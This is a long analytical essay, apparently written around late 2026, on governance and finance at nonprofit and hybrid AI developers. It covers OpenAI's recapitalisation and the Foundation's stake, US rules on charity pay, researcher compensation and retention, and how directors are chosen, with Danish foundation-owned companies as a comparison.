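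OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have removed both the caps and most of the nonprofit's power. The new PBC would have run the whole business. The nonprofit would have received shares at a value set by independent advisers, hired its own staff and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of people who financed the mission, though critics could reply that this was the structure's whole purpose.

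In May 2025 OpenAI revised its plan. It would still remove the caps, but the nonprofit would keep control of the board and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change of mission. Not For Private Gain objected that the old operating agreement had put the mission above everything else, while directors of a PBC would not have to. The final terms only partly met this objection, because they put the mission first only in decisions on safety and security.

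The episode suggests that investors cared much more about the caps on their returns than about who appointed the board. SoftBank's published condition concerned how returns would be distributed, and it still provided the money after OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. Other laboratories may therefore be able to keep an unusual board if they offer investors ordinary financial terms.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

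Microsoft had to agree as well, because its veto right from 2019 covered a change of structure. In September 2025 the two companies signed a provisional agreement, and on 28 October they completed the exchange, which turned every capped interest into ordinary stock in OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation took about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without the recent funding rounds.

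Microsoft also got better terms on AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could have cut it off from future models by declaring that AGI had arrived. Now an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's rights to the models last until 2032 either way.

Besides its 26% stake, the Foundation received a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares later at a price fixed in advance. The Foundation gets shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year, which few companies of this size have ever managed. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, and ignoring new shares, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the potential reward "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

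The other is Class N stock, the source of its power over the PBC's board. This power doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns. An example shows why this matters. Suppose the company has 1,000 shares and the Foundation owns 260 of them. The company then sells enough new shares to outsiders to make up 15% of the enlarged total, which takes about 176. The Foundation still has 260 shares, but out of 1,176, so its stake is

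0.26 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.221, or 22.1%.

The Foundation hasn't necessarily lost money, because the company now has the cash the buyers paid. The Foundation's Class N rights have not changed. After five rounds like this one it would own 11.5% of the company, and after ten about 5%, but it would still appoint every director.

A round like the first of these has probably happened already. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake has fallen to roughly 22%, worth about $190 billion. Articles still tend to give the stake as 26%.

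Dilution weakens the Foundation's control in one way, by making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Shareholders can, within limits, remove a director with two-thirds of their votes. When the Foundation owned 26%, holders of about 90% of the other shares had to vote for removal to reach that threshold. At 22.1%, the figure is about 86%, and if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would be 67%. The Foundation's ordinary shares therefore still help protect the directors it appoints, though most of its control comes from Class N stock.

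### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain cites press reports that OpenAI was then considering giving the nonprofit about $30 billion of stock, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The bid was awkward because a charity's directors should not give up its assets for much less than they are worth, and Musk had offered about three times as much.

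OpenAI's lawyers called the $97 billion bid a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt the company's fundraising. They also argued that the bid had become irrelevant once the nonprofit kept control, since nobody was selling control. That argument doesn't settle how much the nonprofit's rights to future profit were worth, and the nonprofit did exchange those rights. The bid was still an issue the following spring, when Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's own lawyers had accidentally opened the door to evidence about it at the trial of his lawsuit.

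The professional valuers disagreed even more widely. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The final deal implied $500 billion. A 26% stake is worth $32 billion to $46 billion at Morgan Stanley's valuation, $92 billion at Goldman's and $130 billion at the deal's. In a deposition, Altman defended the $500 billion as the price willing buyers had paid willing sellers. But those buyers expected shares without profit caps, so some of what they paid for was profit that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit.

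EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The $167 billion total is 1.7 times what Musk had offered, and the Foundation still appoints the board.

In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps. Nobody outside the company can calculate what that right was worth because OpenAI has never published the caps, as Not For Private Gain complains, but a simplified calculation shows what its value depends on. Suppose OpenAI would have had to pay out $500 billion before every investor and employee reached their cap, and that the nonprofit would have received 2% of that and everything afterwards. Under the new terms, it gets 26% throughout, leaving aside the warrant and future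 dilution.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit under the old terms | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $510 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two columns are equal at about $660 billion. In general, the old terms yield more once total payouts pass 1.3 times the amount needed to satisfy all the caps. Kahn noted in 2023 that Apple was earning about $100 billion a year, so $660 billion is less than seven years of Apple's profits. That sum is well within what OpenAI's investors are hoping for.

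OpenAI's best reply is that the $500 billion would have grown. It has raised about $155 billion since the recapitalisation. If returns on that money had been capped at five times the investment, those investors alone could have claimed another $775 billion ahead of the nonprofit. And if they had refused to invest on those terms, OpenAI might never have earned enough to reach the caps. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, made a different argument about timing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". A charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI can do more with $10 billion now than with a share of enormous profits afterwards.

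This argument is reasonable, and the Foundation probably got a good price if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company. But the old terms were designed for the possibility that OpenAI would achieve its founding goal and make so much money from AGI that the public would need a legal claim on it. In that case the Foundation probably got a poor price. Its position is far worse than under the old terms, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much the warrant makes up for this.

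Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant, by rewarding tenfold growth in 15 years, gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when it is also the body that can halt the release of an unsafe model. The concern is fair, but the old structure had a worse version of the same problem. The nonprofit earned almost nothing until profits were gigantic, so it had a strong financial reason to gamble on reaching them. With ordinary shares, it has something to lose if a gamble goes wrong. But caution could also lose it money, since a 10% fall in the share price after a delayed release would have cost it $14 billion at the end of 2025.

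### How much did the caps hold back fundraising?

| When | Money from investors |
|---|---|
| 2019, first round | Over $100 million |
| 2019, Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2021, Microsoft | Up to $2 billion |
| 2023, Microsoft | $10 billion |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion |
| April 2025, SoftBank and partners | $10 billion |
| **October 2025: the caps end** | |
| December 2025, SoftBank | $22.5 billion |
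| March 2026 | $122 billion committed |
| Autumn 2026, round still open | About $11 billion so far |

The sums before the October 2025 recapitalisation total about $30 billion over six years. Other investors in SoftBank's round put in up to $8.5 billion more during 2025, some of it perhaps before the recapitalisation. The sums afterwards total about $155 billion over 13 months. SoftBank has been the largest single supporter, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives its total investment as $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company.

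The new structure alone does not explain the increase. Investors were putting large sums into AI companies generally in 2026, and Anthropic, which never had caps, also raised far more than in earlier years. The October 2025 deal changed more than the caps. Fortune reported that it lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft.

SoftBank's 2025 contract is better evidence, because it gives two amounts from the same investor at the same valuation. News outlets reported at the time that SoftBank would cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. Even $20 billion was twice what OpenAI had once expected to need for AGI. The caps therefore did not prevent OpenAI from raising tens of billions of dollars, though they might well have prevented the $122 billion round.

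Offering ordinary shares has not made fundraising easy for OpenAI. In September 2026 it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by early November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Investors who once worried about the company's structure now have reason to worry about its losses. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

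### Selling shares to the public

An initial public offering (IPO) would let OpenAI raise money from anyone with a brokerage account. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, but within weeks it was considering a delay. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. As of December 2026, OpenAI plans to sell shares in the first half of 2027. Anthropic went public before it, on 19 November 2026.

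A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, so people who buy the company's shares can't elect any, and a takeover bidder can't win control by buying up the stock. Because the mission comes first in safety decisions, the directors could lawfully hold back a profitable model even if the share price fell.

Investors accept weak voting rights when they like a business. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares let him outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, and people still buy the stock. But Zuckerberg loses billions when Meta's share price falls. The OpenAI Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares, keep the Class N stock and go on appointing the board with no money at stake. That might make the mission safer, since the Foundation would no longer lose money by being cautious, but it would give shareholders more reason to be nervous.

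In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar describe a letter from their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. The coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups wants the SEC to pause the IPO, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks its structure poses to investors.

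Bracy and Aguilar point out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation leave "safety and security decisions" undefined, although the Foundation has sole authority over them. They add that California's attorney general is investigating the company, and that no 501(c)(3) charity has ever taken a company it controls public, so investors would have no earlier case to learn from. They also worry about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from companies that go public at high valuations.

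The coalition's request is sound, though it is slightly odd for a group that wants the Foundation to use its power to warn investors that it might. OpenAI has told attorneys general that the charity is firmly in control and told investors that they now hold ordinary stock. A prospectus has to satisfy both audiences, and buyers can sue over false statements in it. If OpenAI writes that the Foundation may stop a major release at any time, shareholders will have had fair warning, but if it plays down the possibility, the attorneys general will have good reason to ask whether the control is real.

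### DeepMind's attempt

DeepMind's founders did this in the opposite order, selling the London laboratory to Google first and then seeking a charitable structure. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years for more independence and had proposed, among other things, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google turned them down, and DeepMind's staff learned that spring that the talks were over.

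DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debts. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled OpenAI before the first investor arrived, so Microsoft and SoftBank could not change the terms without its board's agreement. DeepMind's founders, however, needed Google to agree to give up control of a laboratory that it had bought and was still funding. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

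## Recruiting and paying researchers

Shares make up most of a researcher's pay at many frontier AI companies, and a nonprofit has none to give. It can offer a large salary instead, because the American legal limit on charity salaries rises with market pay.

### What a charity may pay

The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), a manual for the US tax agency's examiners, defines reasonable pay as what similar organisations, including taxable companies, would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. An AI charity can therefore compare its salaries with Google's, and a written offer from a competitor counts as evidence that a salary is reasonable.

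Penalties apply only to people who have had substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, and to their relatives. Directors and chief executives are always covered. A researcher with no management duties usually is not, though a research director who controls much of the budget might be. If a covered person receives more than their work is worth, the difference is an "excess benefit".

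Suppose a charity pays its research director $3 million for work worth $2 million. The director owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $250,000, and must return the extra $1 million with interest. If the director doesn't return it in time, they owe a further tax of 200%, or $2 million. Managers who knowingly approved the payment owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

The penalties do not apply to fixed pay in a new recruit's first contract, provided that the recruit had no influence over the charity before signing and then does the job. A charity can therefore bid quite freely for a star researcher from outside, but it has to be more careful when it renews the contract.

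A board can also protect its decision in advance. The IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* sets out three steps:

1. Directors with no conflict of interest approve the pay beforehand.
2. They obtain and rely on data about comparable pay.
3. They record their reasons at the time.

The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it finds strong enough evidence against the board's data. OpenAI followed this kind of procedure as a nonprofit. It reported in *Schedule O* of its 2018 tax return that a committee of disinterested directors set senior pay using data on comparable pay.

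### The tax on pay above $1 million

Even a reasonable salary can attract a separate tax. A nonprofit owes an excise tax on the part of a covered employee's yearly pay above $1 million, at the corporate tax rate, which Ropes & Gray's *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax* (2026) gives as 21%. On a cash salary of $3 million it comes to

0.21 × ($3 million − $1 million) = $420,000.

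The employer pays this on top of the salary, so the researcher costs $3.42 million.

Until recently the tax covered only a nonprofit's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in an earlier year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended it to potentially any employee, and the IRS (2026) confirmed that the change applies to tax years beginning after 2025. A laboratory paying 50 researchers $3 million each would have owed $2.1 million in its first year under the old rule and would owe $21 million under the new one. A listed company faces a similar cost only for a few top executives, whose pay above $1 million it cannot deduct from its taxable profit.

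Pay from related organisations counts towards the $1 million, as EY (2025) notes, so a nonprofit cannot avoid the tax by splitting one person's salary with a subsidiary. But the tax covers only people who work for the nonprofit, so it does not apply to a researcher employed solely by a for-profit subsidiary. This is another reason to put the laboratory in a company.

### Cash against shares

Now suppose a company offers the same researcher $1 million in salary and shares currently worth $2 million. Both offers appear to be worth $3 million when they are made.

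| What the shares do | Company job pays | Nonprofit job pays |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | $7 million | $3 million |
| Keep their value | $3 million | $3 million |
| Become worthless | $1 million | $3 million |

If the shares will either triple or become worthless, the company's offer is worth more on average than the nonprofit's when the chance of tripling is above one in three. A cautious researcher might still take the nonprofit's cash. But the nonprofit spends $3.42 million to make its offer, while the company spends $1 million and its shareholders bear the rest through dilution. To match in cash what the company's offer would be worth if the shares tripled, the nonprofit would have to spend $8.26 million.

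The recent rise in share prices has made caution look expensive. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion after its September 2025 funding round. In February 2026 investors valued it at $350 billion before their new money and $380 billion after it, and by late May it was valued at $900 billion before new money, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Ignoring shares issued to staff in between, each share rose to about four and a half times its earlier value in nine months.

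A nonprofit can promise bonuses for staying several years or reaching a research goal, and some of these would imitate the way shares keep people at a company, but it has to raise the cash to pay them. Ai2's entire five-year award of $152 million would pay about nine researchers $3.42 million a year each for five years, with nothing left for computers.

### What OpenAI paid as a nonprofit

OpenAI's early tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, are unusually good evidence of researchers' pay because charities have to disclose their highest salaries. In 2016 OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million. It paid Ian Goodfellow, who had invented a way to generate realistic images, $808,243 for about ten months, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel $425,000 for about seven. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that these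 sums included signing bonuses.

Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times" what he accepted, and that others had done the same. If the best offer was only twice as high, he gave up half his potential pay. His later salaries were much lower:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019, with pay from the for-profit arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 | $263,441 |
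| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 | $466,932 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 | Not listed |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 | $41,692 |

Metz reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could get $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at large technology companies. By 2018, OpenAI's research director was therefore earning less in cash than these specialists could get elsewhere in salary and stock.

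Computing and other non-salary costs grew much faster than salaries, and seem to be what made the nonprofit's budget unsustainable. Staff accounted for more than $7 million of the roughly $11 million it spent in 2016. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, its 113 employees cost $15.4 million in 2018, or about $136,000 each, which was only 30% of spending.

OpenAI's mission and a good salary were enough to recruit famous researchers, but several soon left for something they preferred. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy moved to Musk's Tesla while Musk was on OpenAI's board. Of the three famous researchers on the 2016 tax return, only Sutskever was still there full-time two years later.

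### Profit units and the new price of talent

OpenAI's capped-profit company gave its staff profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of profits that might never arrive. To let staff turn units into cash, OpenAI occasionally arranged sales to investors. A sale in early 2024 valued the company at $86 billion. In October 2025, shortly before the recapitalisation, staff and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of their holdings at a valuation of $500 billion.

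After 2019, the tax returns therefore show very little of what OpenAI's leaders earned. Fortune (2024) found that Sutskever received $322,201 in 2023, which made him one of the highest-paid officers on the form. Brockman's reported pay in 2024 was $240,176 plus benefits, but in 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that his stake was worth close to $30 billion.

Ordinary employees have also been paid extremely well. The Wall Street Journal calculated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across a staff of roughly 4,000. A nonprofit would need about $6 billion a year to replace those shares with cash, before salaries and excise tax.

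Offers to the most sought-after researchers are far higher. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had refused about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. Deitke had earlier worked at Ai2, where he helped build Molmo, a family of open models that process images. These packages were largely stock and went to very few people, so they are a poor guide to normal pay, though a small laboratory may depend on those few people.

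### Why people left the Allen Institute

Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026 and went to Microsoft, where he was leading the Superintelligence team by August, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led work on Ai2's open models, also moved to Microsoft, and other former Ai2 researchers followed.

The explanation given at the time for Farhadi's departure was mainly about computing. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that a nonprofit struggles to pay for such research when companies are spending billions. Departing executives and their boards rarely cite the executive's own pay, so it may have mattered more than anyone admitted. Still, the computing explanation fits the job Farhadi took. Foley describes Farhadi's aim as building Microsoft's own frontier models,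 and Ai2 could not have given him the computers for that, whatever salary it offered.

Ambitious researchers want computers to run experiments on, and a shortage of computing power makes a nonprofit less attractive even to people who care little about pay. If a donor endowed Ai2 with enough money to match Microsoft's salaries, Ai2 might still struggle to recruit researchers without more computing power.

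Ai2's openness probably made its staff easier to poach, because a rival can study the published data and code and see precisely what a team has achieved and who did the work. Rivals can learn less about the researchers at a company that keeps its methods secret.

### How much pay will people give up for a mission?

Economists have looked for a nonprofit pay discount since at least the 1980s, with mixed results. Burton Weisbrod found in 1983 that lawyers at nonprofit public-interest firms earned about 20% less than they could have earned in private practice. Laura Leete (2001), using the 1990 US census, found almost no average gap between nonprofit and for-profit workers after comparing people in the same occupations and industries, though some industries had a discount and others a premium. People seem willing to accept lower pay for the work itself rather than for the nonprofit form. A hospital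 nurse may do much the same work under either form, whereas a public-interest lawyer chooses different clients from a lawyer in private practice.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) is closer to the case of an AI laboratory. It tests whether researchers accept less money from employers that let them choose their own projects and publish the results. Stern surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and compared the job offers each had received. This held ability constant, which matters because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, about a quarter less in the case of permission to publish. The discount disappeared when Stern compared offers across scientists instead.

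The result is encouraging for an open laboratory like Ai2, because frontier companies now publish much less than they once did. But a discount of a quarter would only bring a $3 million offer down to $2.25 million, and a nonprofit that can afford $500,000 would need a discount of more than 80%. Stern's biologists were choosing between salaries that differed by thousands of dollars, and people may be less willing to give up a sum that would let them retire. Any employer can also gain the same advantage by letting researchers publish, while a nonprofit that forbids publication for safety reasons loses it.

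In January 2016 Sutskever emailed his OpenAI co-founders that the organization should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Chan Loui concluded from the emails released in Musk's lawsuit that recruiting was the main benefit the founders saw in being a nonprofit.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting part of Musk's case. They said OpenAI had used its structure and its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to recruit people who believed they would be building AI for humanity rather than for shareholders. They recalled Altman telling staff at a meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was "paramount". They argued that removing the nonprofit's control would betray the people who had joined on those terms.

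Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration. He had left after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, and he called the Charter "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". In his view, it put no real check on the company's pursuit of AGI. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and twelve people are a small fraction of everyone who has left OpenAI. His charge that the Charter was a deliberate trick is hard to prove, but the founders' emails are good evidence for the weaker claim that OpenAI gained recruits from promises it later found inconvenient.

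Markov's choice of employer also suggests that idealists don't necessarily need a nonprofit. Dario Amodei, whose salary on OpenAI's 2018 return was $384,167, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a PBC. Chris Olah, who received the highest salary the nonprofit paid directly in 2019, was another founder. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic offered them a safety mission and shares. A nonprofit that relies on its mission to attract staff has to compete with companies that offer both.

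### Who stays, and where their loyalties lie

A nonprofit can probably recruit researchers who want to publish openly, academics who would otherwise earn a professor's salary, and people who distrust the frontier companies. It can also hire people who are already rich, since another few million dollars matters less to them. LawZero's plan suits these recruits well. Engineers who know how to train a model on tens of thousands of chips will be much harder to keep, because their skills are worth the most to companies and a small laboratory offers little chance to use them.

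A nonprofit developer at the frontier would probably have to rely on very rich donors or pay people through a company, as OpenAI did. Owning a stake in the company changes what the staff want. An employee with $5 million in unsold shares loses $500,000 if a delayed release cuts the company's value by 10%. The employee may still support the delay, but has a financial reason to hope it is judged unnecessary. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 unless the board reinstated Altman, they had a pending sale of their units to lose, which the staff of a pure nonprofit would not have had.

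Shares can also discourage people from criticising a company. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing units they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign although his units made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The company had also been able to decide who took part in each sale of units, and for a time former employees could sell much less than current ones.

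Giving staff regular chances to sell their equity, however, may make them more independent. A researcher with several million dollars in the bank can resign over a dangerous decision more easily than one who lives from month to month.

Staff shares may also carry votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees could together overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. Employees who joined for the mission might vote to defend it, but their vote would also affect the value of their own savings.

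A developer that pays in shares can reduce these pressures by promising in writing that nobody loses earned shares for criticising the company, and by letting former employees sell on the same terms as current ones. It can also pay its safety staff mostly in cash, so that the people who advise the board on a release have less to lose from a delay.

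## Choosing the directors and deciding who can remove them

A nonprofit's founders can write almost any rule for choosing its directors. At OpenAI's nonprofit, as at many charities, the sitting directors choose new ones. A nonprofit can instead give this power to its members or to outside bodies, and in a company the shareholders normally have it. Whoever chooses the directors can usually remove them too, and directors tend to take that into account when they make decisions.

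### Who should do the choosing?

A self-perpetuating board suits founders who fear that somebody will buy control or dilute their purpose. Directors who care about safety can pick successors who also care about it, and they can recruit a specialist who would not win an election. The arrangement fails if they pick their friends, or if they disagree and pick nobody. Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and news reports that autumn described the remaining six as unable to agree on replacements.

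Members who elect a nonprofit's directors can vote out a board that has drifted from its mission, but outsiders can join to sway the vote. The Sierra Club's members elect its directors by ballot. In 2004, several candidates wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration, and opponents accused outside groups of urging sympathisers to join just to vote for these candidates, who lost badly. An AI developer would be a more tempting target. If it had 100,000 members and charged $50 to join, anyone with about $5 million could sign up enough supporters to outvote the rest. Restricting membership to the staff would prevent that, but staff who own shares in a subsidiary would have a financial interest in how they vote.

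Some foundations let an outside body choose their directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882 (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*). An academy has its own reputation to protect and no stake in the company, but it may be better at judging scientists than at judging who will stand up to a chief executive. A government with the same power might want the developer's models for its army. Outside electors may also not use their power. Danish law lets a company's employees elect a third of the parent foundation's board, but they did so at only 21% of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied.

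Shareholders are the most motivated electors, since they lose money when the directors do badly.

### What shareholders can do that nobody can do to a charity

| | Ordinary listed company | Charity without members |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Shareholders vote, usually every year | The sitting directors choose |
| Removing directors | Shareholders vote them out | Fellow directors, or a court in serious cases |
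| Lawsuits over mismanagement | Any shareholder can sue on the company's behalf | Mainly the attorney general |
| Hostile takeover | A bidder can buy a majority of the votes | Impossible, because there are no shares |
| Share price | Changes every trading day | None |
| Compulsory disclosure | Audited accounts, regular updates and prompt notice of major events | One public return a year |

Elections are weaker in practice than the table suggests. The board normally nominates one candidate for each seat, and a shareholder who wants somebody else has to pay for a campaign. These campaigns sometimes succeed. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded the big pension and index funds to vote three of its candidates onto the board. Nobody could run a campaign like that against the directors of a self-perpetuating charity.

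A shareholder who sues over mismanagement usually does so in the company's name, and any damages go to the company. Courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision, so these suits mainly catch conflicts of interest and gross neglect. In a Delaware PBC, shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. They must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a listed company the size of Anthropic, $2 million would be a tiny stake, so many investors could bring such a case. Someone harmed by the company's AI couldn't use this rule without buying shares first.

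The threat of a takeover disciplines managers even when no one bids. If managers waste money, the share price falls, and a bidder can buy the company cheaply, replace the board and profit from running it better. A wasteful charity faces no such threat, but a reckless competitor also can't buy a careful one. OpenAI's board refused Musk's bid in 2025, whereas directors of an ordinary company who refused a generous offer would risk losing their seats at the next election.

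A share price also reflects information from thousands of people who are trying to make money by being right. In October 2026, when Anthropic had applied to list its shares but had not yet listed them, people were already betting on its value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz reports that the implied value fell by only about 4% on the company's third-quarter results, because traders already knew it had been through a difficult period. A charity has no share price to help people judge its directors' work. But a share price measures expected profit, so it might well rise on news of a model that is both very capable and rather dangerous.

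Of the differences between nonprofits and listed companies, disclosure is probably the one that ought to embarrass nonprofits most. A charity's annual return lists its directors, highest salaries and grants, but it can arrive more than ten months after the year ends and needn't describe any risks the charity is taking. A listed company has to describe its risks, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Anthropic explained its share classes in detail when it wanted to sell shares to the public. A few weeks earlier, loops (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that key documents about who controls the company were still secret. A nonprofit developer could voluntarily publish quarterly accounts and a frank list of risks at very little cost.

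### Why economists expected ownerless boards to fail

The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen set out the standard theory in two 1983 papers, *Separation of Ownership and Control* and *Agency Problems and Residual Claims*. They called the people entitled to whatever is left after an organisation pays its bills "residual claimants". In a company, these are the shareholders.

Fama and Jensen divided any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. Managers propose decisions and carry them out. If they don't bear most of the financial consequences, other people should approve the decisions and check the results, which is why large organisations have boards. In a listed company, the threat of a takeover is a further check on managers if the board fails.

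A charity has no residual claimants, so Fama and Jensen thought donors needn't worry that owners would pocket their gifts. The staff can still waste the money, however. Fama and Jensen argued that charities cope by filling their boards with outsiders, often large donors who serve unpaid, and by giving few votes to managers. Large donors have a reason to check how the charity spends their money.

This remedy suits a laboratory funded by gifts, but it fits OpenAI poorly because nearly all the money now comes from investors in, and customers of, the company the charity controls. The charity receives hardly any gifts, so it has no donors left with much reason to watch the accounts.

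Evelyn Brody, an American scholar of nonprofit law, gave the charge its best-known name in *Agents Without Principals* (1996). An agent acts for somebody else, the principal, who can give instructions and dismiss an agent who ignores them. A charity's directors supposedly act for donors, beneficiaries and the public, but these groups normally can't instruct or dismiss them, so lazy or mistaken directors can carry on as they are.

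But Brody did not think companies were so different. Shareholders in a large company are scattered and mostly passive, and both kinds of organisation have to please whoever supplies their money and labour. So it is not quite right to say that a self-perpetuating board answers to nobody. In 2020 OpenAI's directors had no shareholders who could vote them out, yet the organisation built a commercial product because it needed to show its investors revenue. A board that formally answers to no one may end up answering informally to people nobody chose for that role.

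### Danish companies that nobody owns

Denmark is a good place to test the theory, because many of its large companies belong to foundations with self-perpetuating boards. The founder typically gives a controlling stake to the foundation near the end of his life, and can't take it back. Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and Novo Nordisk. The foundations' directors have very little financial incentive, since they get no shares or bonuses, and Hansmann and Thomsen put their average pay at about $13,000 a year. A state regulator checks that they obey the law and the charter, but it can't intervene just because they are running the company badly, and outsiders generally can't sue.

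The performance of foundation-owned companies suggests that ownerless boards are not as bad as the theory predicts. Danish figures for 1982 to 2008 show that these companies' average return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money) was close to that of family companies and companies with scattered shareholders, and that their earnings were steadier. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* examined stock returns and market values from 1996 to 1999, a hard test for companies that may not be trying to please stock-market investors. Hansmann and Thomsen count it among several studies that found roughly equal performance.

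Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. These findings are consistent with patience, which the founders of a cautious AI developer would want. The low turnover of managers is harder to interpret, because an inattentive board would also rarely replace them.

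Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge some problems with the comparison. Foreign buyers tend to acquire the best ordinary Danish companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the data, so the ones left for comparison may be unusually weak. A foundation-owned company that struggles to raise capital may also take only its best opportunities, which would give it a high average return even as it missed many worthwhile projects. A nonprofit AI developer has much the same problem. Smaller foundation-owned companies did worse than other companies, and larger ones did better.

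Results from abroad are mixed. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies had somewhat weaker financial performance. In the United States, Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick (2008) found strong signs of inefficiency at Hershey, the chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust. But they relied on share prices around a single incident, and Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey beat both its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years.

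### Which boards did better

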